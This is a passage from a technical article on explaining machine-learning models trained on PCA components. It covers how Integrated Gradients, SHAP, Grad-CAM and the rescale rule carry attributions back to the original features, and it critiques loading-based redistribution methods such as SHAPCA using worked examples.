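The two components have equal attributions, but x1 accounts for more than the whole score and x2 lowers it. x2's total is only −0.5 because its effects through z1 (+0.5) and z2 (−1) partly cancel. For x = (2.83, 0), the score and component attributions are the same, but both rows of the table would be (2, 0).

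In this example, the feature attributions also predict what happens when one input returns to its baseline. Setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 4.5, and setting x2 to zero raises it by 0.5. Setting z1 to zero removes all 4 points, although its attribution is only 2, because the components interact and the features do not. If the classifier instead added up separate functions of each component, the component attributions would predict these changes and the feature attributions generally would not.

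The rows depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the components by 45 degrees and adjust the classifier to match, the components become x1 and x2, and the rows become (4.5, 0) and (0, −0.5). The column totals stay the same because g has not changed, so they are safer to report than the individual entries when two eigenvalues are close and the axes are unstable.

Both sets of attributions must use the same baseline. For raw spectra, an analyst might choose zero intensity at every wavelength, which corresponds to the component values −Wᵀmean. Setting the components to zero instead makes the average spectrum the baseline, so the two sets of attributions generally add up to different totals.

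### The same table in neural networks

The table comes from research on the hidden units of neural networks. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used the chain rule to split Integrated Gradients into the part that flows through each unit, which they called conductance. They tested it on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern. Over 100 images, switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the prediction. A filter's conductance correlated at 0.79 with the drop in score when only that filter was switched off. A simpler measure, gradient times activation, reached 0.92, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this test artificially favours it.

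In most networks, a straight line in the inputs becomes a curve in the hidden units. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that a unit's total conductance equals a path attribution along that curve. Total conductance can therefore differ from ordinary Integrated Gradients on the hidden layer, which follow a straight line. PCA is linear, so it maps the straight line in the inputs to another straight line, and the two methods agree exactly.

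PCA also makes the table quick to compute. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their implementation of conductance scaled poorly. With PCA, W is constant, so one run of Integrated Gradients on f supplies every D_k, and the table then needs only multiplication. For a spectrum with 400 wavelengths and ten components, the table has only 4,000 entries.

An analyst can also add up entries over a group of features, such as a band of wavelengths. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) does this with image regions. In a photograph of two traffic lights, it ranks hidden units by their contribution through the pixels around one light. After the top 1% of units were removed, the attributions moved from one light to the other. An analyst could do the same with a spectrum to find which components carry the influence of a particular absorption peak.

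The conversion also works in reverse, giving attributions to components for a model that takes the original features as inputs. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends Integrated Gradients to any invertible, differentiable transformation of the inputs, so that a model trained on a raw signal can be explained in terms of frequencies or independent components. PCA is one such transformation if every component is kept. A laboratory could therefore train a model on raw spectra and report attributions to components where those are easier to name.

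### PCA as the first layer of a network

Standard explanation software handles the conversion automatically if the projection is part of the model. Nguyen and colleagues use this idea in a training method called PCsInit:

1. Run PCA on the training inputs and keep enough components for a chosen share of the variance (95% in their experiments).
2. Use the loadings as the weights of the network's first layer, with no activation function after it.
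3. Keep that layer fixed and train the other layers for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data.
4. Release the first layer and train the whole network for another 170 epochs.

The fixed phase lets the later layers adapt to the components before the first layer starts to change. One variant, PCsInit-Act, adds an activation function after the first layer. Another, PCsInit-Sub, saves time by running PCA on a subset of the data.

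Nguyen and colleagues compared these methods with five-layer networks trained on components in the usual way. They report accuracy as curves, without a table of final figures. PCsInit and its variants did better on most of the six datasets. The basic version was consistently better on a heart dataset and about equal on Ionosphere, a radar dataset. The usual method was more accurate on Micromass, which has 1,087 features and only 360 samples. Several of the datasets are small. The heart data has 267 cases, so a 30% test set has about 80, and one case changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point. Averaging over ten splits reduces this noise.

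PCsInit networks also took longer to train over many epochs, because their first layer receives every original feature in every epoch, whereas the usual method computes the components once and then trains on the smaller inputs.

The benefit for explanation comes entirely from step 2. Once step 4 begins, the first layer's weights are no longer PCA loadings, its outputs may be correlated, and training can bring back directions that PCA dropped. This produces a different model, which may be more accurate. A hospital that has already validated a network trained on components only needs to add W as a fixed first layer.

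Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the advantage with SHAP values for one case from the heart data. With PCsInit, each feature gets one value, and feature 28 has the most influence. With the usual method, they show approximate values for the features' contributions through the second component, and note that the same feature can have different values through different components, which they consider a drawback of training on components. With Integrated Gradients, a feature's values through the different components would be entries in one column of the table that sum to a single exact attribution for the feature.

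### Heatmaps through a PCA layer

Grad-CAM is a popular way to show which regions of an image a convolutional network relied on. It takes the coarse feature maps from the last convolutional layer, weights each by the gradient of the score, and adds them into a heatmap. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) extends it to networks that compress an internal layer with PCA and then classify the components with a support vector machine (SVM). In the paper's experiments, PCA reduced 30 internal activations to three components.

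PCA-Grad-CAM applies the chain rule, with the PCA loadings as one matrix in the product of derivatives. For each component, it draws one heatmap of the regions that push the component up and another of those that push it down. SVM-Grad-CAM does the same for the SVM classifier's score. Before negative values are removed, the SVM heatmap is the sum of the component heatmaps weighted by the SVM's gradient.

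The heatmaps made some components interpretable. In a network that distinguished cats from dogs, cat faces raised the first component and dog faces lowered it. In one trained on chest X-rays, regions associated with COVID-19 raised the first component and regions associated with pneumonia lowered it. For both networks, the SVM heatmaps looked much like those of the first component, which suggests that the SVM relied mainly on that component.

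Omae and Takahashi tested the heatmaps by restoring each image piece by piece, starting with the most highlighted regions, and measuring how quickly the score responded. They then deleted regions in the same order. The SVM heatmaps beat a random order in both tests on all six datasets. All eight component heatmaps they tested beat it when regions were restored, but only five did when regions were deleted. The three failures were on the chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Omae and Takahashi suggest that in these cases the highlighted regions were enough to produce the component's value, but other regions could produce it too. Random order is a weak comparison, since a heatmap that only marked the main object would probably beat it too.

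Automatic differentiation would give the same gradients if someone rebuilt the PCA and SVM stages in a deep learning framework. The explicit formulas make that rebuilding unnecessary because they use the parameters of models already trained in ordinary machine learning libraries. Like plain gradients, the heatmaps do not satisfy completeness. A strong "up" heatmap also doesn't mean that the component's value is positive in that image.

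### Classifiers without a gradient

The classifier doesn't have to be a neural network, since Omae and Takahashi's formulas also cover SVMs with linear or curved decision boundaries. Networks with ReLU units have kinks where the gradient is undefined, but a path usually crosses these only at isolated points, which do not affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives an exception, max(x1, x2) with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), where the whole path runs along the kink and the attribution does not exist.

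Gradient and path attributions fail on tree models because a tree's output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a tree scores 1 if z1 is above 1 and 0 otherwise. Between the baseline and x = (3, 1), z1 rises from 0 to 2.83 and the score rises from 0 to 1, but averaging the gradients at points along the line gives zero for both components. Multiplying by W then gives zero for both features, so the attributions account for none of the change in the score.

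Replacing the jump with a steep but smooth curve would restore completeness. Here x1 would get 0.75 and x2 would get 0.25, in proportion to how far each moves z1. But these would be attributions for the smoothed model, and in a forest with hundreds of trees they could depend on the choice of smoothing. Explaining the forest itself requires a method that uses only its outputs, such as Shapley values.

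## Shapley values and perturbation methods across the projection

In the running example, Shapley values give the same feature attributions as Integrated Gradients. Switching on x1 alone moves the case from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 0), where g is 4.5. Switching on x2 alone moves it to (0, 1), where g is −0.5, and switching on both gives 4. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives 4.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2.

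These values come from running the method on the composed model g. There is no general way to convert existing Shapley values for the components into Shapley values for the input features, although the contribution table does this conversion exactly for Integrated Gradients.

### Why component values cannot be converted

With two components, the Shapley calculation runs the classifier at four points: (0, 0), (2.83, 0), (0, 1.41) and (2.83, 1.41). With two features, it also uses four points, but only the first and last are the same as in the component calculation. Switching on x1 alone gives x = (3, 0), whose components are (2.12, 2.12), and switching on x2 alone gives components of (0.71, −0.71). The component calculation uses neither of these points, so the classifier could have any score at them without changing the component attributions.

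For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 if z1 is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. For any threshold between 0 and 2.83, switching on z1 raises the output from 0 to 1 and switching on z2 does nothing, so the component attributions are 1 and 0. The feature attributions depend on the threshold:

| Threshold on z1 | Output with x1 alone | Output with x2 alone | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
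|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tree tests whether the contributions from x1 (2.12) and x2 (0.71) add up to enough to cross the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, either feature is enough on its own. At 2, only x1 is, and at 2.5 both are needed.

The three trees have the same projection matrix, case, baseline and component attributions, but different feature attributions. A formula that uses only those four inputs therefore can't give the correct feature attributions for all three trees.

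### Running the method on the composed model

The exact remedy is to run the attribution method on g. For each subset of the original features, the software keeps those features, fills in the rest from a background case, projects the resulting row with W, and runs the classifier on the components.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put scaling, one-hot encoding (one yes-or-no column per category) and the classifier into a single pipeline and ran SHAP on the original table. One reason was that switching yes-or-no columns separately can create impossible cases, such as a person with two values for a single category. PCA can be another step in the same pipeline. LIME and occlusion, which replaces one input at a time and records the change in the score, work on the pipeline in the same way.

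The first difficulty is that g has more inputs than f. For a spectrum with 400 wavelengths reduced to ten components, f has 1,024 subsets of inputs, and a computer can evaluate them all. But g has 2^400 subsets, more than 10^120, so the analyst has to sample. A common method is to switch on the inputs one at a time in random orders and average the change in output each one causes. A single order takes 401 model evaluations for the wavelengths and 11 for the components. The projection adds little work, because switching on one wavelength changes each component by one loading times the change in intensity.

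Sampling also makes the results vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues ran the same explainer twice on the same trained network and the same rejected loan applicant. The top three features changed from credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration to savings, checking account status and credit history, even though the model was confident about this prediction.

Part of the variation comes from the background cases that fill in absent features. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background cases, a number common in SHAP tutorials. Replacing random cases with the centres of clusters reduced the variation, but the results could then differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Larger background samples take longer to process. Explaining predictions for 9,000 borrowers with ten features, 100 background cases and 1,024 subsets took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or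 roughly ten seconds per borrower.

The second drawback is losing TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for trees. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains how it uses the structure of a decision tree to avoid summing over every subset of inputs. Each split tests one input, so the output at a leaf depends only on the few inputs tested on the way to it. A recent version, described in *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the depth of the tree.

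A tree trained on the components z is not a tree in the original features x, because each split tests a weighted sum of features. The split "z1 above 2", for example, becomes "0.71·x1 + 0.71·x2 above 2", and with dense loadings every split involves nearly every original feature. Even a tree with one split then compares a weighted sum of 400 wavelengths with a threshold, which makes it a weighted vote. Computing exact Shapley values for weighted votes is a classic hard problem, with no known method that is fast for all weights.

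Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even without PCA. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that interventional Shapley values can be computed efficiently for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles used for regression, but that the problem is intractable in the worst case for several kinds of neural network and for tree ensembles used as classifiers. An analyst with a neural network would therefore usually have to approximate the values with or without PCA. If the classifier is linear, g is linear too, and a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the average.

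If exact values matter more than detail, the analyst can group the inputs. Dividing 400 wavelengths into ten bands and switching each band on or off as a whole brings the number of subsets back to 1,024. Each band then gets an exact Shapley value, although this generally differs from the sum of its wavelengths' individual values.

### Whether the projection must be invertible

Nguyen and colleagues argue that SHAP explanations of a network trained on components can only be approximate for the original features, because W may not be invertible. This is a fair objection to methods that map component scores back to the features, such as spreading each score over the features by their loadings. It does not apply to running SHAP on g, which maps x to z and then to the model's score, because the analyst already has x and doesn't need to reconstruct it.

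Suppose PCA keeps only z1 and the classifier's score is z1². W is then a single column with no inverse. The composed model is g(x) = (x1 + x2)²/2, which scores 8 at (3, 1), 4.5 with x1 alone and 0.5 with x2 alone, so the Shapley values are 6 for x1 and 2 for x2. These values explain this classifier exactly, even though dropping z2 changes what it can respond to.

Invertibility isn't enough for a conversion either. In the tree example, W is square and invertible, but the component attributions don't determine the feature attributions. The inverse recovers the original features from the components, but calculating Shapley values for those features also requires the classifier's output at new points.

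In a deployed pipeline, W and the mean are fixed, like the classifier's weights, so changing an input changes its components but not the projection. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that perturbation methods work less well because changing the inputs affects the covariance matrix behind the PCA, but this happens only if someone refits the PCA on the changed data.

Refitting PCA after perturbing the data could seriously distort the importance scores. Permutation importance, for instance, shuffles one column of the data and measures how much accuracy falls. Shuffling x1 in the two-feature data destroys its correlation with x2, so a refitted PCA would return almost arbitrary directions, and the classifier would receive components it was never trained on. Refitting makes sense only for a different purpose, such as measuring how much a feature contributes to the whole training procedure, and then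 the analyst should also retrain the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues used Kernel SHAP for their comparison on the heart dataset. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to the model's outputs on subsets of inputs. They could have run it on the ordinary PCA pipeline with the same 44 original features. They needed the extra step through the loadings because they explained f instead of g.

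### The rescale rule

When sampling g is too slow, an analyst can approximate its Shapley values by passing attributions back through the pipeline one stage at a time. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) extended DeepSHAP, an earlier method for neural networks, to mixtures of networks and trees. The full version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022), calls the method Generalized DeepSHAP, or G-DeepSHAP.

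For PCA followed by a classifier, the method has three steps for each baseline x′:

1. Compute the attribution B_k of each component with a method suited to the classifier, such as TreeSHAP for trees.
2. Divide B_k by the component's distance from its baseline, z_k − z′_k. If the distance is zero, set the result to zero.
3. Multiply by each feature's contribution to that distance and add up over the components.

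In one formula, the attribution to feature j is

A_j = (x_j − x′_j) · Σ_k W_jk · B_k / (z_k − z′_k)

Chen and colleagues call this the generalised rescale rule. In a longer series of models, the rule is applied at each stage, starting from the last. The resulting attributions are complete because the features' contributions to each distance add up to that distance, so the features together receive all of B_k. The rule treats each component's attribution as though it built up at a constant rate as the component moved away from its baseline.

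With Integrated Gradients as the component attributions, B_k / (z_k − z′_k) is the average gradient D_k, so the rule reproduces the contribution table exactly unless a component is at its baseline. With Shapley values, the rule is generally an approximation. Chen and colleagues prove that it is exact when every stage is linear. It is also exact when the score is a quadratic function of the components and none of them is at its baseline, because Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on quadratic functions. In the running example, the rule correctly returns 4.5 and −0.5.

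Chen and colleagues recommend applying the rule to many baselines drawn from the data and averaging the attributions. The original DeepSHAP used one baseline, the average case. In the running example, x2 gets −0.5 relative to that baseline. But the mean of x2² over the whole population is 1, the same as its value here, so when the attributions are averaged over many baselines, x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 4.

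### Where the rule and the exact value differ

For the tree that outputs 1 if z1 is above 2, with x = (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the component attributions are 1 for z1 and 0 for z2. z1 has moved 2.83 from its baseline. x1 contributes 2.12 of this and x2 contributes 0.71, so the rescale rule gives x1 0.75 and x2 0.25. The exact Shapley values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, because setting x2 back to zero leaves the output at 1, and changing only x2 from its baseline leaves it at 0.

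In voting terms, the rule divides credit by number of votes, whereas Shapley values divide it by how often each voter is decisive. The rule gives 0.75 and 0.25 for every threshold between 0 and 2.83 because its formula does not include the threshold. These numbers are the average of the exact Shapley values over all such thresholds. The errors could therefore largely cancel in a forest with many evenly spread thresholds, but not in a model that depends on one sharp cut-off.

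The error can be modest for smooth functions. Sundararajan and Najmi compare Shapley values with Integrated Gradients on the cube of x1 + x2, which depends only on the first component. At (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, the score is 216. Shapley values give 170 to x1 and 46 to x2, while Integrated Gradients gives them 180 and 36. The rescale rule gives the same result as Integrated Gradients because it divides the credit in proportion to each feature's share of the distance.

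The treatment of zero denominators can hide large effects. For the earlier classifier z1·z2, the input x = (2, 2) has components 2.83 and 0. The score and both component attributions are 0, so the rule gives both features 0. But x1 adds 2 points and x2 subtracts 2, as g(x) = (x1² − x2²)/2 shows. Both answers add up to 0, so a completeness check would not reveal the error. If x1 were 2.01, the denominator would no longer be zero and the rule would correctly give 2.02 and −2.

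A denominator of exactly zero is rare when components are continuous, but a small one can also cause trouble. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if z2 is above 0.005, and the case is (2.01, 2), where z2 is 0.007. The exact values are again 1 and 0. The rule gives 201 and −200, because the two features push z2 strongly in opposite directions and the rule divides by their small net effect. This happens only if a threshold falls between the baseline's z2 and the case's, but one such baseline among a hundred would still raise x1's average attribution by about 2, for a model whose output never exceeds 1.

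The 2019 paper tests a refinement called RevealCancel, which handles features that push a sum up separately from those that push it down. On a toy function of four inputs, a version of it came much closer to the exact values than the rescale rule did. RevealCancel would not help with the threshold of 2, because both features push z1 up.

### Tests of accuracy and speed

None of the published tests of the rule used PCA, but several used a similar pipeline in which one model prepares inputs for another. The main measure was an ablation test, in which the researchers substituted average values for the features with the largest attributions and recorded how far the prediction moved. If the attributions rank the features well, the prediction should move quickly.

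In one test, a convolutional network turned images of handwritten digits into features, and boosted trees used those features to recognise zeros with 99.8% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues ablated the top 10% of pixels, the rescale rule did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME and about as well as IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling orders. It was also about ten times faster than these methods, which each used 100,000 samples, according to a 2021 preprint of the paper. Each run explained only five images, but the researchers repeated the test 20 times with new ones.

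The second test simulated a lending pipeline on applications for home equity credit. A fraud model used three of 22 features, a credit model used nine, and the bank's model combined their scores with the remaining ten features. With 1,000 applicants, 100 baselines and the top five features ablated, the rule was competitive with Kernel SHAP and IME and several orders of magnitude faster. It was ten times faster than LIME and much more accurate. The bank's model was weak, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.681 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this matters little for the comparison because the test measures how well an explanation fits the model.

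The 2019 paper had earlier tested the rule on simulated data with 60 features in groups of three, correlated at 0.99 within each group. The model was a recurrent network that fed its outputs to boosted trees. This time the researchers began with every feature masked and restored the highest-ranked ones first. The rule did slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples and IME with 4,000. The paper attributes this partly to noise in the sampled estimates.

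These results support using the rule to rank features quickly. They do not show how close its values are to exact Shapley values, because an ablation test checks the ranking, not the size of each attribution. On the tree with a threshold of 2, for example, the rule and the exact method both rank x1 first, so they would get the same ablation result.

### Pipelines split between institutions

The lending test also showed how several companies could explain a prediction together without sharing their models. The bank explains its own model and sends the attributions for the fraud and credit scores to the companies that supplied those scores. Each company applies the rule to its own model and sends back the attributions for its original features. In the simulation, this showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since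 the last missed payment. The companies must agree on the baselines.

This could help a lender that buys component scores from a vendor. The lender has f, while the vendor has W and the original features. The lender would send the component attributions for each baseline, and the vendor would convert them with the formula above. To sample g, one party would have to run both stages, or the two would have to exchange new component values for every subset.

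The arrangement doesn't fully protect the vendor's matrix. With a single fixed baseline, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives a weighted sum of that feature's loadings, and the lender knows the weights. A lender that also knew the applicants' original features could generally solve for the loadings from about as many cases as there are components.

The rule can also give different attributions for two pipelines that compute the same g. Sundararajan and Najmi made this objection to the original DeepSHAP with the product x1·x2·x3, where every input is 1 and every baseline is 0. If the program multiplies x1 and x2 first, passing attributions back through the steps gives ¼, ¼ and ½, whereas the Shapley values for the whole function are ⅓ each. PCA pipelines have the same problem. In the tree example, if we rotate the components into x1 and x2 and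 adjust the classifier to match, the outputs stay the same, but the rule's attributions change from (0.75, 0.25) to (1, 0).

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gains speed by giving up accuracy and can violate implementation invariance. They suggest using it for debugging and for finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend running a method with stronger guarantees to completion or using an interpretable model, but they accept that neither may be possible when companies keep their models private. A lender that runs its own PCA doesn't have this problem and can sample g directly.

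### Later work on estimation

Researchers have since worked to make the estimates themselves more accurate. One approach, "compress then explain", selects a small set of background cases that closely represents the full data. Hwang and colleagues found that it can reduce how much the size of attributions varies between runs, but that the rankings remained about as unstable as with randomly selected cases.

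Fast exact methods also continue to appear for particular kinds of model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which estimates Shapley values for networks that map one function to another, cites a linear-time exact method for product-kernel models. These include support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on distances between cases. A rotation preserves distances, so a machine of this kind trained on every component, without rescaling, is also a Gaussian-kernel machine in the original features, and a fast method for product-kernel models could run directly on those features. Dropping or rescaling components changes the distances, so this generally no longer works.

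## Redistributing component scores by their loadings

Many published pipelines use a simpler conversion than the rescale rule. They run SHAP on the components, multiply each component's SHAP value by its loadings, and add up the results for each original feature. This multiplication by W converts gradients exactly, but it generally gives wrong answers for Shapley values, even when PCA keeps every component.

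Feigl, Roesky and colleagues (2022) call the method PCA SHAP in *Learning from mistakes*. They trained a model to predict the errors of a physical simulation of water temperature in an alpine stream, to find out which weather and flow measurements the errors depended on. Strong correlations between measurements can distort ordinary SHAP values, so they trained the model on components and multiplied the components' SHAP values by signed loadings. Myers, Song and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Chronological age estimation from human microbiomes with transformer-based Robust Principal Component Analysis* for a network that predicts a person's age from the bacteria in gut, mouth or skin samples. Most of their models used 256 components.

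### SHAPCA step by step

SHAPCA, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for medical spectra, uses absolute loadings instead of signed ones. It has four steps:

1. Fit sparse PCA, a variant that sets many loadings to exactly zero, and keep ten components.
2. Train a random forest or a support vector classifier on the components.
3. Compute the SHAP value of each component for each class, with TreeSHAP for the forest and Kernel SHAP for the support vector classifier.
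4. Multiply each component's SHAP value by the absolute values of its loadings, and add up the results at each wavelength.

For a single spectrum, SHAPCA performs the last step separately for positive and negative SHAP values. This gives one map of evidence for the predicted class and one of evidence against it. For a whole class, it first averages each component's SHAP values over all spectra the model assigned to that class, so positive and negative values can cancel.

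The maps appear as shading over the spectrum, which is stronger for larger scores. A colour scale is meant to show whether the intensity at each wavelength is above average (red) or below it (blue). SHAPCA computes the colour by multiplying normalised component values by signed loadings. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, both components in the running example become 2.24. The colour values are then 3.16 for x1 and 0 for x2, so x2 would look average although it is one unit above its mean. Subtracting the average spectrum from the patient's spectrum would show the difference directly.

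### The rule applied to the running example

At x = (3, 1), each component has a SHAP value of 2 and every loading is 0.71 or −0.71. The different versions of the rule give:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loadings | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Signed loadings | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Signed loadings, z1 reversed | 0 | −2.83 | −2.83 |
| Exact Shapley values | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

With absolute loadings, x2 appears in the map of supporting evidence as strongly as x1, although x2 lowers the score. The map of opposing evidence is blank. Signed loadings rank the two features correctly here, but they account for only 2.83 of the 4 points.

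Signed loadings also make the result depend on the arbitrary sign of each component. Reversing the sign of z1 leaves its SHAP value at 2 but changes the sign of its loadings, so the same model and case produce (0, −2.83) instead of (2.83, 0). A software convention for choosing signs makes the result repeatable but doesn't make it more meaningful.

This matters for the microbiome study, which used the scores to trace age predictions back to particular bacteria. Myers and colleagues report, for example, that *Cutibacterium acnes* is more common on younger skin. Earlier studies they cite found the same, and anyone can check it against the measured abundances. The redistributed scores add little evidence about the direction of such an effect.

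Absolute loadings don't depend on sign, but they can't show when two features push a component in opposite directions. In *Explainable Precision Medicine in Breast MRI*, Nowakowska, Borkowski and colleagues (2024) instead report two numbers per feature. They multiply each of the feature's loadings by the SHAP value of the corresponding component, treat the products as a vector, and use its length as the feature's importance. They call the sum of the products the feature's orientation. In the running example, both features have a length of 2, and their orientations are 2.83 and 0. Only the orientations depend on the components' signs.

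### Why the totals and signs are wrong

With B_k as the attribution to component k, redistribution with signed loadings is

A_j = Σ_k W_jk · B_k

The rescale rule has one more factor:

A_j = Σ_k W_jk · (x_j − x′_j) / (z_k − z′_k) · B_k

That factor turns the loadings into shares that add up to 1 over the features. Without it, only the squares of the loadings add up to 1. If a component has 400 equal loadings of 0.05, their absolute values add up to 20, so multiplying them by a SHAP value of 2 spreads 40 points over the spectrum. The signed loadings of z2 in the running example add up to zero, so multiplying by them removes its 2 points from the total.

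Feigl and colleagues acknowledge that their values need not add up to the prediction. They attribute this to overlapping information in the variables, but exact attributions for the composed model add up however correlated the features are, so overlap is not the cause. They also describe loadings as correlations between features and components, another common convention, which would give 2.68 and 0.89 in the running example.

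Rescaling the weights can restore completeness. If an analyst divides each component's absolute loadings by their sum, or uses squared loadings, each feature gets 2. These attributions add up to 4 but are still far from 4.5 and −0.5, because the calculation doesn't use the values of x.

For x = (2.83, 0), the component attributions are again 2 and 2, so absolute loadings still give each feature 2.83. The exact attributions are 4 and 0, since x2 is at its baseline and can't have contributed. In a spectrum, a wavelength with exactly average intensity would likewise get credit if it had a large loading in an important component.

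Nguyen and colleagues also recommend projecting SHAP values back with W. They write that the quality of the result depends on how much information PCA preserves, but in the running example PCA preserves all of it and the result is still wrong.

The rule would be exact if each component contained a single feature with a loading of 1. Sparse PCA comes closer to this. A wavelength with a zero loading in every component correctly gets zero attribution, and errors are confined to wavelengths that share a component. The rescale rule would use the same loadings and component attributions, plus the spectrum and the baseline, which the analyst already has.

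Multiplying coefficients by the loadings is a different calculation, and it is valid for linear models. *An explainable machine learning model based on multidimensional task-state electroencephalography* (2026) uses brain recordings to identify people who have both ADHD and dyslexia. It multiplies its logistic regression coefficients by the loadings and only then takes absolute values. If a component's sign flips, its coefficient and loadings all change sign, so their products stay the same. For the classifier z1 + z2, this gives the correct importances of 1.41 and 0, whereas taking absolute loadings first would give 1.41 for both. These importances describe the model's general sensitivity, so explaining one person's score also requires that person's distance from the baseline.

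### Accuracy on two sets of spectra

Zhang and colleagues tested SHAPCA on two datasets. The first contains 484 Raman spectra of tissue from inside the cheeks of 77 patients. They dropped one of the three classes, healthy-looking tissue from patients with a lesion, and trained the models to tell healthy tissue from potentially malignant lesions. The second contains 5,215 reflectance spectra of materials a surgeon might encounter in bone surgery: muscle, cartilage, bone marrow, two kinds of bone, and bone cement.

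The table gives the mean accuracy over 100 runs and the average similarity between explanations of the same spectrum from different training runs:

| Model | Raman accuracy | Raman similarity | Reflectance accuracy | Reflectance similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, raw spectra | 0.740 | 0.573 | 0.945 | 0.691 |
| Forest, sparse PCA | 0.723 | 0.622 | 0.936 | 0.982 |
| Support vector, raw spectra | 0.757 | −0.068 | 0.993 | 0.371 |
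| Support vector, sparse PCA | 0.681 | 0.242 | 0.972 | 0.459 |

Accuracy fell in all four comparisons, although Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the approach maintains or improves it. The loss was small for forests, but the support vector classifier lost 7.6 percentage points on the Raman data, and its error rate on the reflectance data rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Zhang and colleagues chose the forest with sparse PCA for their explanations because its SHAP values are faster to compute and more stable. On the reflectance data, that model makes about nine times as many errors as the support vector classifier on raw spectra.

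Zhang and colleagues accepted some of this loss to make the maps easier to read. When several settings had similar accuracy, they preferred the one with sparser components.

### Agreement between training runs

To measure stability, Zhang and colleagues trained each pipeline with five-fold cross-validation and explained the same held-out spectra with all five models. They compared the explanations in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for explanations of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones, and Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each one's average.

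The explanations with sparse PCA agreed more in every row of the table, and almost perfectly for forests on the reflectance data. The largest gain was for bone cement, where similarity between the forests' class-level maps rose from 0.334 to 0.971. Zhang and colleagues explain that cement differs from living tissue at many wavelengths, so a forest trained on raw spectra can use almost any of them, and each training run picks different ones. They attribute the better results on the reflectance data to its larger size and its broader, more correlated peaks.

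The reflectance results may be somewhat optimistic. Zhang and colleagues kept each patient's Raman spectra together when they divided the data, but split the reflectance data by individual spectrum. Spectra from the same piece of tissue could therefore be in both the training and test sets.

### Stability without faithfulness

A method is stable if it gives similar maps when the analyst retrains the model. To be faithful, its maps must match how the model uses its inputs. A method that returned the same picture every time would be perfectly stable, but readers would learn nothing about the model from it.

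Redistribution by absolute loadings can make the attributions of different classifiers agree. Take two classifiers for the two-feature data, with scores z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. The first score equals 1.41·x1 and ignores x2, and the second equals 1.41·x2 and ignores x1. At x = (3, 1), their exact attributions are (4.24, 0) and (0, 1.41), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Absolute loadings give (3, 3) and (1, 1), which have a similarity of 1. The two components have identical absolute loadings, so every redistributed map has the same shape, whatever the classifier.

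Sparse components overlap less, so their maps can differ more. But every SHAPCA map is a mixture of the same ten fixed shapes, while a map from ordinary SHAP can vary separately at each wavelength. Any two of the five training sets also share three quarters of their spectra, so sparse PCA will tend to find similar shapes in both.

This doesn't guarantee agreement. On the Raman data, similarity rose only from 0.573 to 0.622 for forests and stayed low for support vector classifiers. Using absolute loadings, which removes some of the minus signs, doesn't explain the high agreement on the reflectance data. Removing signs can raise cosine similarity between unrelated maps, but Pearson correlation, which corrects for a shared positive average, rose almost as much, from 0.685 to 0.977.

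The comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the restriction to ten shapes, because it changed the model and the explanation method together. Ordinary SHAP explained a model trained on raw spectra, while SHAPCA explained a model trained on components. Running SHAP on the composed model would separate the two effects. Shuffling the SHAP values among the components would also be a useful check. If similarity stayed high, the agreement would come mostly from the loadings.

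The same question applies to the breast MRI study, in which Nowakowska and colleagues reduced 1,192 image features to four components and trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The same five features ranked highest in both networks for an example image, and the patterns across the test set were very similar. But both networks used the same loadings, so for any one image, the two lists of 1,192 importances could differ only through each network's four SHAP values.

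Zhang and colleagues did not test the faithfulness of their maps. They could have replaced the highest-scoring wavelengths with average values, rerun the pipeline and measured the change in the prediction. They could also have compared the maps with sampled Shapley values for the composed model.

The highlighted bands make chemical sense. Bone marrow, which is rich in fat, stands out near 1,200 and 1,700 nanometres, where fat absorbs light. For bone cement, one important band is near 650 nanometres, probably because of a pigment that makes the cement visible during surgery. This match is encouraging, but the loadings alone could produce some of it, because PCA finds wavelengths where the spectra vary, and spectra of different tissues vary most where their chemistry differs. A map for a poor classifier could therefore highlight plausible bands too.

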